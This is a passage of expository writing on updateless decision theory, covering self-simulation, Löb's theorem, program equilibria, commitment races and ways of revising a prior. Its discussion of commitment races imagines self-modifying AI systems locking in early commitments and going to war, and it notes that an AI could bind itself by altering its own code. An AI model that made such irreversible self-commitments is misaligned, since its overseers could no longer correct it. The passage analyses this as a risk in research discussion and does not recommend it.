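To carry out the first instruction, she has to start a second run, which starts a third, and no run ever reaches the second instruction. A faster computer would only start more runs. The predictor avoids the problem because it isn't part of what it simulates. Two agents who each begin by simulating the other get stuck in the same way.

An agent can look for proofs about what her decision procedure will do, or assign probabilities to its possible answers, without running the whole procedure. She can also simulate herself with some chance of stopping at each level of the simulation.

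### Proofs about one's own choice

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that chooses a policy by searching for proofs. The agent has mathematical descriptions of her environment and of her own program. She goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one looks for a policy for which she can prove "if my program selects this policy, this outcome follows". She adopts the first policy for which she finds such a proof.

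Suppose a blackmailer runs a copy of an agent's program and threatens the agent only if the copy would pay. The agent's best outcome is to lose nothing. She can't prove that paying leads to that outcome, but she can prove that refusing does, because the copy would refuse too and the blackmailer would leave her alone. She doesn't have to be told where her copies are, since any proof about the environment already covers them.

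No general method can settle whether a proof exists, so this defines the best policy but isn't a program anyone could run. An agent who searches for only a limited time can go badly wrong, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show in *Embedded Agency* with the five-and-ten problem. She can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. She looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If she finds one in which x is larger than y, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10. Surprisingly, if she searches for long enough, she always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

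The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb proved that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that kind of conditional only for statements it can prove anyway.

Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The agent knows her own program, so she can reason as follows:

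1. Suppose P has a proof. I will find it, and I will take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because I get $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because I don't take the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

She finds the proof and takes the $5. P sounds false because people hear its second half as a claim about what would have happened if she had taken the $10. In logic, the second half means only that she doesn't both take the $10 and get something for it, which is true because she doesn't take the $10. More thought won't help her, because the proof contains no mistake.

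According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the usual repair is to have the agent take a bill if she finds a proof that she will leave it. She looks for such a proof before she compares the bills. Taking the bill would make the proof's conclusion false, so a consistent system contains no such proof. The first step of the argument above then fails, because she can no longer show that a proof of P would lead her to take the $5. She can still prove that taking the $10 gets her $10.

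The version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe has a similar safeguard, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked out in 2014. If the agent could prove that she would not select some policy, she could also prove that selecting it leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood. If she then selected that policy, she would have proved something false, which can't happen as long as arithmetic is consistent.

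The safeguard works only when she reasons about herself. Suppose she is advising a simple program that always picks "low", worth 1, when it could pick "medium", worth 2, or "high", worth 3. She can prove that it never picks "medium", so she can also prove that picking "medium" would get it 3, and she may recommend "medium". She can compare her own options by proof only because she can't prove in advance which one she will take.

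### Probabilities over one's own policy

An agent who reasons with probabilities also relies on not knowing her choice yet. Suppose she is deliberating about Newcomb's problem and assigns probability 0.7 to taking both boxes and 0.3 to taking only one. Her program has only one output, so one of these choices is mathematically impossible. She doesn't know which, just as she might not know the thousandth digit of pi, so she can work out what to expect in either case without contradicting her beliefs. If she assigns probability 0.29 to "I take one box and it is full", then the probability that the box is full, given that she takes only that box, is 0.29/0.3, or about 97%.

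Once she is certain that she will take both boxes, the same calculation gives 0/0, which is undefined. An agent can also go wrong before she is certain, as the EDT agent did when she took $1 because she believed that only a cosmic ray could make her take $100. Soares and Fallenstein call such correlations spurious because they concern what might cause an agent to take the larger sum, when she wants to know what would happen if she took it.

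One remedy is exploration, or choosing at random once in a while. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) applies it to an agent who faces a long series of similar problems. The agent reasons with a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent occasionally takes the $10 at random, learns that doing so gets her $10, and starts taking it on purpose.

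Exploration fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying on her side of a bridge, 10 for crossing safely, and 0 if the bridge blows up. A troll blows it up if she crosses as a random experiment, so every experimental crossing gets her 0. Even if she starts out believing that it is safe to cross on purpose, she seems to end up deciding not to. Let Q be "if I cross, I get 0". If Q had a proof, she would cross only at random, the troll would blow up the bridge when she did, and Q would be true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that Q has a proof, so she stays where she is.

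Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment, asking what would happen if most of the inductor's initial weight favoured crossing. If the argument holds, an agent who uses probabilities instead of proofs still faces the five-and-ten problem, as long as her probabilities have to be consistent with what she can prove.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

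Too much knowledge can also hurt an agent who never considers her own output. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, she faces Newcomb's boxes with much more computing power than the predictor has. She can reproduce its calculation and find out whether box B is full. Either way, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both. The predictor can't follow her calculation step by step, but it can work out that someone who checks the forecast first will take both boxes. It therefore leaves box B empty, and she gets $1,000. A less capable agent who couldn't reproduce the forecast and took only box B would have received $1 million.

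Soares and Fallenstein report a similar game devised by Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't know the details of UDT but has heard that it predicts people very well, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

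Demski's solution is for the agent to think in two stages. After a short calculation, she chooses a policy for how to use whatever she works out later. She then thinks for much longer and acts on her findings as the policy specifies. If the first stage is short enough, the predictor can reproduce it and learn her policy. When she chooses the policy, she doesn't know the forecast and can see that it will depend on her choice, so the best policy is to take one box even if she later works out what is inside.

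The predictor might fill the box for anyone it considers at least 95% likely to take only that box. She can then make almost $50 more on average with a policy of taking both boxes just under 5% of the time.

Demski calls this method "just a dirty trick". The agent has to fix her policy after her beliefs have become sensible but before she learns the forecast, and the method doesn't specify when that is. The method does show that an agent can use her full computing power without losing to a weaker predictor, as long as she decides early enough what to use it for.

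### Simulations that can stop

An agent can also simulate herself without simulating herself forever if each simulation has a chance of stopping without starting another. Game theorists have studied this with program games, in which each player submits a program to play for her, and each program can read the other's code. Suppose the programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating gives the other player $3 and defecting gives oneself $1. If both cooperate, they get $3 each. If both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, she gets $4 and the other gets nothing.

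The earliest solution, from the 1980s, was a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting something different. But an extra space in one player's code makes both programs defect. A more natural program would run the opponent's program and copy what it does, but two of these would simulate each other forever.

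Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, adds one instruction at the start:

1. With a small probability e, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do what it does.

When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At every level, the program has a chance e of cooperating without simulating the other. If e is 1%, the chain has 99 simulations on average, and the chance of more than 500 is under 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so the two original programs always cooperate.

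An opponent that always defects gets $4 with probability e and $1 otherwise, which comes to $1.03 when e is 1%. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets

1 + 3e + q(2 − 3e)

on average. It therefore does best by always cooperating as long as e is below 2/3.

These programs cooperate because the programmer wrote cooperation into the first instruction, not because the simulation shows that cooperating is a good idea. If that instruction were to defect with probability e, two copies would always defect, because each level of simulation returns the answer from the level below.

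Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, although their reasoning may look circular. It is provable that if there is a proof that they cooperate, then they do, and by Löb's theorem such a proof therefore exists. Oesterheld points out in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) that the argument also works with cooperation and defection swapped, so a program that looked for proofs of defection would defect against its copy.

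The two kinds of program also cooperate with each other, although one reasons and the other simulates. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves it as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, the proof-based program cooperates.
2. If the proof-based program cooperates, so does the simulating program, either at random or by copying it.
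3. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both cooperate.

Players who write their programs separately therefore have a reasonable chance of cooperating, even if they have different ideas about how to do it. But programs that reason with probabilities have more trouble. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes one that cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to. This program isn't the best response to a copy of itself, presumably because an opponent can cooperate slightly less without being punished for it.

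Oesterheld's program has a weakness: it cooperates with anything that always cooperates, even a rock with "cooperate" written on it, when it could safely take the extra dollar. Oesterheld told Filan that this would be hard to fix and may not always be a mistake. An opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that first checks how you treat such programs. If you defect against the first, the second may detect that you exploit programs that always cooperate.

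*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) presents programs that can sustain many more outcomes than Oesterheld's earlier ones. It also proves that, unless the programs share a source of randomness, simulation can't sustain every outcome that comparing source code can.

### Watching the same simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let both players watch the same simulation of their game before they choose. A single simulation doesn't help them cooperate. Only the real players have a simulation to watch, so all the players can tell whether they are real or simulated. The real players know that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. The simulated players can foresee this and know that their own choices won't change it.

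Suppose the simulated players can also watch a simulation, and so can the players inside that one. Each time, there is a 1% chance that the device will not run another simulation, and the players at that level must choose at once. The players one level up see that choice and then make their own, and so on up to the real players. Everyone cares only about the real payoffs.

A player who sees five simulations below her doesn't know how many levels are above her. However many simulations she sees, the probability that she is real is 1%. Halfers and thirders can agree on this figure because she knows how many simulations are below her when she chooses, and only one pair of players in any game sees that number.

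Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen somebody defect. If one of them defects now, there is a 1% chance that she is real and gains $1. There is a 99% chance that she is in a simulation, in which case everyone above her sees it and defects, and the real player gets $1 instead of $3. On average, defecting costs her

0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97

so she cooperates. At these payoffs, cooperation holds up as long as the device runs each further simulation with a probability p of at least one third. A CDT agent can accept this reasoning, because her choice causes what the players above her see.

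The main theorem in the paper is that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game over and over, with each round counting p times as much as the one before. This means that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both. The proof compares the two through a third game:

1. In the repeated game, if the weights of all the rounds add up to one, the first round has weight 1 − p, the second p(1 − p), the third p²(1 − p), and so on.
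2. Imagine a game that ends after each round with probability 1 − p and pays only for its last round. The probability that a given round is the last is the same as its weight in the repeated game, so the expected payoffs are the same.
3. The simulation game is this third game under another description. The deepest simulation is the first round, and the real choice is the last.

Results about repeated games therefore carry over, including the folk theorem. If p is high enough, the players can sustain any possible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than $1, the lowest average payoff the other can force on her. This includes unfair arrangements, such as one where a player must accept the other's defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Always defecting is also still an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if they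 all expect to gain from it, since each would have to agree to let a program play for her.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation. If the device never runs more than four, a player who sees four simulations knows that she is real, and she defects. A player who sees three then knows that anyone above her will defect whatever she does, so she defects too, and the same argument applies to players who see fewer. To cooperate, the players need to be unsure how many simulations there could be.

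The agents also have to be unable to tell a simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange if two donors each send a short program to a trusted third party, who runs the simulations and pays out whatever the top-level programs choose. It is much harder if the programs have access to their owners' bank accounts, because the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks.

### Agents who learn to predict themselves

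The programs in these games start with each other's code or a device that runs it. By contrast, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study an agent who has to learn about herself and her surroundings from experience in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of her hypotheses describes a whole universe, including her own actions, so she learns from what she does as well as from what she observes.

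Suppose she is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma above against someone who may think much as she does. She assigns 45% probability to universes where both cooperate, 45% to those where both defect, and 5% to each mixed outcome. If she cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.45/0.5 = 90%.

| | If she treats her action as evidence | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other cooperates if she does | 90% | 50% |
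| Chance that the other cooperates if she defects | 10% | 50% |
| Expected value of cooperating | $2.70 | $1.50 |
| Expected value of defecting | $1.30 | $2.50 |

Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent as acting as if her actions decide which universe she lives in. She follows evidential decision theory (EDT), so she would also have to explain why smoking is not evidence of a lesion. She isn't updateless either, so she would keep her $100 after learning that Omega's coin fell tails.

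Meulemans and colleagues avoid 0/0 by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that she gives every possible action a positive probability. She can meet this requirement by including among her hypotheses a universe where everything happens at random. But a positive probability doesn't guarantee a sensible estimate. If she takes the $5 in all her other hypotheses, her estimate of what the $10 bill is worth comes entirely from the random universe, where it could be worth anything.

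The regress also arises when the agent chooses which hypotheses to consider. She can be sure of learning to predict accurately only if one of them matches the real universe, including her own way of deciding. Suppose none of them includes her policy, so she adds one that does. This changes her beliefs, which may change her best policy, and her hypotheses may not include the new policy either. Adding a hypothesis that does could change her beliefs again.

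The solution is a set of hypotheses that includes agents who reason with that same set. Earlier researchers built one with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle can answer at random when a definite answer would make itself false. Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to agents who include themselves in their hypotheses, and prove that an alternative exists, which they call a reflective universal inductor. With either, an agent's predictions about itself and other agents of the same kind eventually become accurate. Both are mathematical ideals, and the proofs don't provide a program that anyone could run in full.

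One of the agents in the paper avoids the regress by predicting only her later choices, not the one she is making. For each action available now, she predicts what would follow if she then behaved as she expects to, and she takes the action with the best predicted result. As she sees herself choosing this way, she learns to expect better choices from her later self, which also improves her estimates of the present options. Under some further assumptions, she ends up choosing as well as if she had planned indefinitely far ahead.

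## From which state of knowledge should a policy be judged?

An agent who learns from experience keeps changing her beliefs, so she needs to know which beliefs to judge her policies by. Most of the cases so far stated the probabilities she should start with. Omega's coin was fair, for example, so she gave heads and tails equal weight. Outside thought experiments she has to start from guesses, and some of them will be bad. UDT tells her to keep judging policies by those first guesses, however much she learns later.

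### Practice tosses

In a version of counterfactual mugging from Demski and colleagues, the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. If that toss comes up tails, Omega asks her for $10. If it comes up heads, Omega gives her $100, provided it predicts that she would have paid on tails.

If she sees ten practice tosses all come up tails, the chance of tails on the next toss is 11/12. Whether she should pay depends on what Omega forecasts.

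Omega may forecast what she would do after the practice tosses she actually saw. If those tosses make the chance of being asked p, paying is the better policy when

(1 − p) × $100 > p × $10

which is true when p is below 10/11. After ten tails, p is slightly above that, so she should refuse.

Omega may instead leave the practice tosses out of its forecast. On heads, it gives her the $100 with a probability equal to her chance of paying on tails, averaged over all the practice tosses she might have seen. A policy of paying after ten tails now earns her money even when the practice tosses were mostly heads.

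| What Omega forecasts | Average cost of a policy of paying after ten tails | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice after the tosses she saw | $0.83 | $0.76 |
| Her choice averaged over all the tosses she might have seen | $0.83 | $8.33 |

When Omega ignores the practice tosses, the gain is ten times the cost after any run of tosses, as it would be for a fair coin, so she should pay no matter which tosses she has seen. She should take the tosses into account exactly when Omega does. A UDT agent gets both versions right because her prior covers every possible bias.

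### Lizard World

She gets them right only if her prior contains nothing else that matters. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent whose prior includes some chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards admire people who update, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega, as Omega's rival No-mega does.

Suppose her prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1%, and otherwise she will play Nesov's game on Earth, with stakes of $100 against $10,000. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. A policy of refusing is worth 1% of the lizards' reward, so refusing is better if the reward is above about $490,000. With a reward that large, she will refuse to pay Omega because of the lizards' reward, even if she has lived on Earth for decades without seeing a lizard.

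She would pay if her prior left such worlds out. But an agent who has to learn which world she is in needs a broad prior, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A broad prior will include many strange worlds.

In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader objected that updating doesn't solve this problem. Even someone who updates might go her whole life without eating apples because her prior favours a god who rewards this after death. Demski answered that UDT is significantly worse off, because an updateful agent can forget about Lizard World once she sees that she is on Earth, and a UDT agent can't. Another reader suggested that worlds that reward refusing and worlds that punish it might cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case but thought it unlikely that everything would cancel.

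### The same digit every week

Demski also imagines that Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted she would pay. Over 50 years, she hands over $260,000 for the sake of the $26 million she would have received on heads. The calculation is the same each week, so a UDT agent who pays once pays every time.

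Some of Demski's readers were content with this. He expected more of them to feel uneasy if Omega used a binary digit of pi instead of a coin. Before working out the digit, the agent can be as unsure of it as she is of a coin toss, but afterwards she knows that the other result was never possible. One reader would pay every week if Omega used a coin but leaned towards never paying if it used the digit, because a world with a different digit would conflict with other things the reader knew.

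The case for paying is the same every week, so it is hard to say in which week paying becomes absurd. An easier calculation shows the problem. Suppose a newly built agent has not yet done any arithmetic and gives even odds that 123 × 456 is odd. Omega asks her for $100 a week and tells her that it would have given her $10,000 a week if the product were odd. Judged by her initial beliefs, paying is an excellent policy. A moment's thought would have shown her that the product is even, because 456 is even. But if she keeps judging the policy by her initial beliefs, she will pay for the rest of her life because she had not done this calculation on her first day.

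Demski and colleagues call this kind of prior "terrible", because a logical inductor's earliest probabilities for mathematical statements can be almost anything. They want an agent to treat her later calculations as she treats the practice tosses, acting on them whenever that is the better policy.

It is hard to say what the agent has observed when all she has done is think. Her observation could be the full list of her beliefs at that moment, but a statement of that list would be far longer than any she has considered, so she has no probability for it and can't include it in a policy. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for assigning probabilities to such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules and a few others would let a UDT 1.0 agent reason sensibly about her own calculations.

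### How far back should she go?

If an agent's first beliefs are poor, she might judge policies from a slightly later time. Cole Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found that they disagreed about which time to use. The strongest view, according to his *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), is that she should judge from the earliest possible time, even before she existed, because somebody may have studied her program when deciding whether to create her. At that point she would know nothing about the universe except what she could work out by pure reason.

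She could instead judge policies from what she knew shortly after her creation, when she knew some basic facts. Wyeth asks why she wouldn't simply commit herself then, and answers that she can't think of every useful commitment at once, so UDT lets her make them retroactively as she thinks of them. He suspects that UDT is really a theory for agents with limited time to think. That makes it a bigger problem for her to keep her early beliefs about logic, since one mistake about mathematics may make her follow a stupid policy forever.

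Wyeth sees this as a conflict between consistency and learning. The usual arguments for having probabilities are based on consistency, because someone whose probabilities don't fit together will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money. UDT extends this demand for consistency to all of an agent's choices over time. But an agent can have a bad prior and still be consistent, and if she has to stay consistent with that prior, she can't correct it.

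Wyeth would rather start with an EDT agent who uses everything she currently knows to choose policies for the future. Like the EDT agent who made her commitments on Tuesday, this "Son of EDT" pays Omega only in games she thought of in time, and he thinks it reasonable to ask no more of her. But if she can modify herself freely, she may do so in her first moments, when she knows as little as a UDT agent. Wyeth hopes she would need to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that she should modify herself, so that her lasting commitments would rest on better beliefs.

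His criticism is strong against a UDT agent with a fixed, early prior, but it is a weaker argument for waiting, because an agent who waits until she knows more can lose out to one who doesn't.

### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. These are one driver's payoffs:

| | The other yields | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| She yields | 3 | 1 |
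| She dares | 5 | 0 |

If she thinks the other driver will yield with probability q, daring is worth 5q and yielding is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so daring is better when q is above 1/3.

Suppose she plans to find out what he will do and then choose her best response, which is to yield if he dares. If he knows this, he will dare, and he gets 5 while she gets 1. If she has already committed to daring and he finds out, he will yield and the payoffs are reversed. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

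Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, points out that which driver counts as first depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time she commits, not on the clock. A driver who thinks about her opponent for long enough may work out that he has committed to daring, and then she can only yield. She would have done better to commit before she started thinking. So would the agent in Newcomb's problem who could calculate the predictor's forecast and lost a million dollars by doing so.

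This is a reason to commit while she still knows very little. If her first guess is that q is 0.4, daring is worth 2 and yielding 1.8, so she commits to daring. If the other driver makes the same guess, he commits to daring too. They crash and get nothing, although each chose the best policy by their own prior and both could have had 3.

Kokotajlo worries about AI systems that can rewrite themselves, because becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. He imagines two systems that each resolve early to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from an agreement. Many years later they meet, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war.

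Kokotajlo argues that even systems capable of foreseeing this problem may commit before they are wise enough to choose well. They would all gain from learning more first, but each would gain from committing a little earlier than the rest. He answers the objection that people seldom carry out costly threats by arguing that an AI could bind itself for life by altering its code, which people can't easily do. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to hold himself to it.

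A better commitment for a driver than daring is to yield if the other driver's policy is to yield to her, and to dare otherwise. Once he learns this, yielding gets him 3 and daring gets him nothing. Two drivers with this policy can both get 3 if each can tell what the other's policy is. But she will crash if he committed to daring without learning her policy. In games with more than two options, the players also need to agree on what counts as cooperating, which Kokotajlo's two AI systems did not do.

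*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that each side refuse to simulate the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He still thought the proposal might prevent disaster when two commitments overlap slightly, for example when one party demands 55% of a pie and the other demands 50%.

### Can she know in advance what to ignore?

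Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, argued in 2024 that an agent faces the same trade-off with every piece of information. If her actions depend on it, she can respond well when it matters, but other people may exploit her response. If she ignores it, nobody can use it to influence her, but she may drive straight into an oncoming car.

Soto argues that it would not help her to learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on what she had learned, including the fact that the other driver has committed to daring. If she decides beforehand, so that nothing she learns can influence the decision, she is relying on her prior again. He concludes that no rule about what to ignore works for every agent regardless of her beliefs.

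Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness, as he understood it, does not make an agent afraid to learn. An updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as her past self would have wanted. She never needs to stay ignorant, because she doesn't have to act on what she finds out. The only exception would be if somebody made a special effort to punish her for knowing something, which would also leave the punisher worse off.

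Soto agreed that a UDT agent can look at whatever she likes. If her policy is to dare no matter what she sees, watching the other car does her no harm. But her prior still has to determine which facts may influence her, and agents with different priors may settle on policies that clash. The two drivers who both started with q at 0.4 could watch each other all the way and would still crash.

Yudkowsky's reply works for a single agent judged by her own prior, but it doesn't show that several such agents will avoid disaster together. Soto takes him to believe that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to coordinate, and disagrees. He says that greater intelligence makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of oneself, because the copy improves at the same rate. Agents who are better at reaching agreements may also be better at cheating on them.

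### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* recommends keeping one's prior about physics while learning about logic, and a reader of Soto's essay suggested much the same. An agent who does this pays Omega every week when the offer depends on a coin. When it depends on a digit of pi, she stops paying once she has worked out the digit, and when it depends on the product of 123 and 456, she never pays once she can multiply.

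She always has a reason to think more clearly, because her policies improve as her mathematics does. But she gives up any gains from logical versions of counterfactual mugging unless she commits before doing the calculation. The reader who proposed this accepted the loss because such games seem rare.

Soto doubts that they are rare, because bargaining can have the same structure. If she calculates from the other driver's program that he has committed to daring, she takes that result into account and yields. A driver who knows how she thinks will commit to daring and get 5, leaving her with 1. She avoids the crash, but anyone who thinks less than she does can take advantage of her.

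The line between observing and calculating is also hard to draw. If she reads the digit of pi in a book, she observes something she could have calculated. If she treats the two differently, whether she pays Omega depends on whether she looked the digit up or worked it out.

### Deferring to the right earlier self

On any partly updateless view, the agent chooses which facts to ignore. If she might learn three facts, there are eight possible choices, from ignoring none to ignoring all of them. She could also adopt a more complicated rule, such as taking five facts into account only if at least three turn out to be true. Many of these choices can't be ranked as more or less updateless. For example, an agent who ignores only how the coin fell and one who ignores only the digit of pi are updateless about different things.

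UDT1.01, a version of UDT by the LessWrong writer Diffractor, gives a more definite answer. An agent uses her present beliefs to judge an action's ordinary effects on the future. When her action matters because of what it implies about other possible situations, as when Omega forecasts it, she uses the beliefs of her most recent past self who did not yet know which situation would come about.

A later self would know that the coin landed tails and see no point in paying, while an earlier self would prefer to leave the decision to someone better informed. With the biased coin, if Omega takes the practice tosses into account, the policy should be judged by the self who has seen ten tails but not the toss that counts. That self puts the chance of tails at 11/12, so the agent refuses to pay, as the best policy requires.

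An agent who follows UDT1.01 can also override her earlier self when her present beliefs give her a strong enough reason. If she once judged a promise worth keeping to save a life, she may still break it to save the world. For the digit of pi, she consults the beliefs she held just before working it out, when she probably knew far more mathematics than on her first day. But if she gave the digit even odds at that point, she will presumably go on paying every week.

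### Revising the prior

Sometimes the agent's prior is bad because a possibility never occurred to her. Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss an example in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and yields if he foresees that she would dare even against someone who dares. She gets 0 if she dares and he yields, −1 if she yields to him, and −10 if they crash. Always daring looks like a perfect policy to her because she expects him to foresee it and yield. Then he dares, and she realises for the first time that some drivers dare whatever anyone else does.

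A closed-minded agent carries on with her plan. An open-minded one asks what prior she should have started with if she had thought of such drivers, and then follows the policy that is best by that prior. If that prior gives them probability c, always daring is worth −10c and yielding to a darer is worth −1, so she yields if c is above 1/10.

This differs from updating because she still doesn't use the fact that he has dared. If c is 5%, always daring is worth −0.5, so she dares. But an ordinary predictor would have foreseen this and yielded, so the driver coming towards her must be one who never yields, and she is certain to crash. She is in much the same position as MacAskill's agent with the bomb. Open-mindedness helps an agent who has overlooked something, but it doesn't help one whose prior was reasonable and who has been unlucky.

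Other people can also exploit Alice's willingness to revise her policy. If c is above 1/10, an ordinary predictor can dare to make Alice think of reckless drivers and yield. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her. Macé and colleagues show that she can't always do this and also follow the policy that is best by her revised prior. They think she should follow that policy, even if a predictor can sometimes exploit it.

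Demski's defence of open-mindedness applies to agents who are unsure which prior is right. He imagines people designing a UDT machine who have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates. They can't tell which is theirs, but the machine will be able to. They would want it to find out and use that one, not act forever on a mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position as the machine, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

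Demski considers the reply that an agent has to trust her own prior because she considers it the most accurate one she has. He points out that she can expect her later beliefs to be better without knowing yet what they will be. Another reply is that an agent who departs from UDT will have a reason to modify herself until she follows it. He answers that an agent with a poor enough prior will probably modify herself anyway, out of ignorance.

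He suggests, but doesn't insist on, a rule called Eventual Learning. The agent judges policies by beliefs that lag behind her present ones, but she must eventually take every fact she learns into account. If the lag is one year, she gives Omega $100 a week for 52 weeks and then stops. She loses $5,200, and would have received $520,000 if the coin had landed heads. The rule doesn't set the length of the lag. A longer lag preserves more of the benefits of being updateless, but she also acts on her mistakes for longer.

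### Bargaining between possibilities

An agent can also stop paying at some point by treating the possible outcomes as parties to a negotiation. Suppose Omega will make five requests, all based on the same coin, and the agent has $500. In Demski's version, the agent chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, whereas UDT would maximise the average.

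| Payments of $100 | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

She should pay every time to maximize the average, which would leave her with nothing on tails, but only twice to maximize the product. The product calculation assumes that without an agreement she would have nothing on heads or tails. But she could keep her $500 on tails, so no agreement to pay would benefit her there. Demski says the payments would have to be part of some larger bargain.

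Soto commented that an agent can't get the benefits of both using and ignoring what she knows, since for any one request she must do one or the other. Demski replied that over many requests she can get some of both benefits by using her knowledge for some and ignoring it for others. Both are right, but Demski's point doesn't help an agent who faces a choice only once.

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turned the idea into a more definite proposal. His example is an AI whose designers think it equally likely that people value rainbows or puppies. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI can find out within seconds which they value.

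In the simple version, people care only about the world they live in. In the other version, they care just as much about what the AI would have made in the world where people had different values. Demski calls this second kind of caring "nosy neighbors".

| The AI's policy | Average value, simple version | Average value, nosy version |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
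| Make whatever people value | 95 | 95 |

In the simple version, a UDT agent finds out what people value and makes it, but in the nosy version it makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT takes as its baseline what an updateful agent would do, which here is to make whatever people value. For each hypothesis, it calculates how much a policy would gain over that baseline. Among the policies that do no worse than the baseline under any hypothesis, it chooses the one whose gains have the largest product. In the nosy version, no policy is better than the baseline under both hypotheses, so the AI makes whatever people value.

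One reader thought that the AI should simply make rainbows, since people with nosy values don't mind which world they are in and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that Geometric UDT is better by people's true values, whatever those are. This is not true on his own figures. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them, and Geometric UDT gets them only 100. Geometric UDT does guarantee that they never end up with nothing, but it lowers the average value by 5.

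The method also fails if two hypotheses about value are exact opposites. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product of gains is always zero and the method can't identify any improvement on updating. Demski acknowledges this and suggests that the AI might have to settle for a policy that suits a large enough group of hypotheses.

The proposals give different advice about Omega's weekly requests:

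| How the agent judges policies | After seeing the coin fall tails | After working out the digit of pi |
|---|---|---|
| UDT with her first prior | Pays every week | Pays every week |
| Updating on calculations only | Pays every week | Stops paying |
| UDT1.01 | Pays every week | Probably pays every week |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Pays unless she revises her prior | Pays unless she revises her prior |
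| Eventual Learning | Pays for a time, then stops | Pays for a time, then stops |
| Geometric UDT | Depends on how she divides up her prior | Depends on how she divides up her prior |

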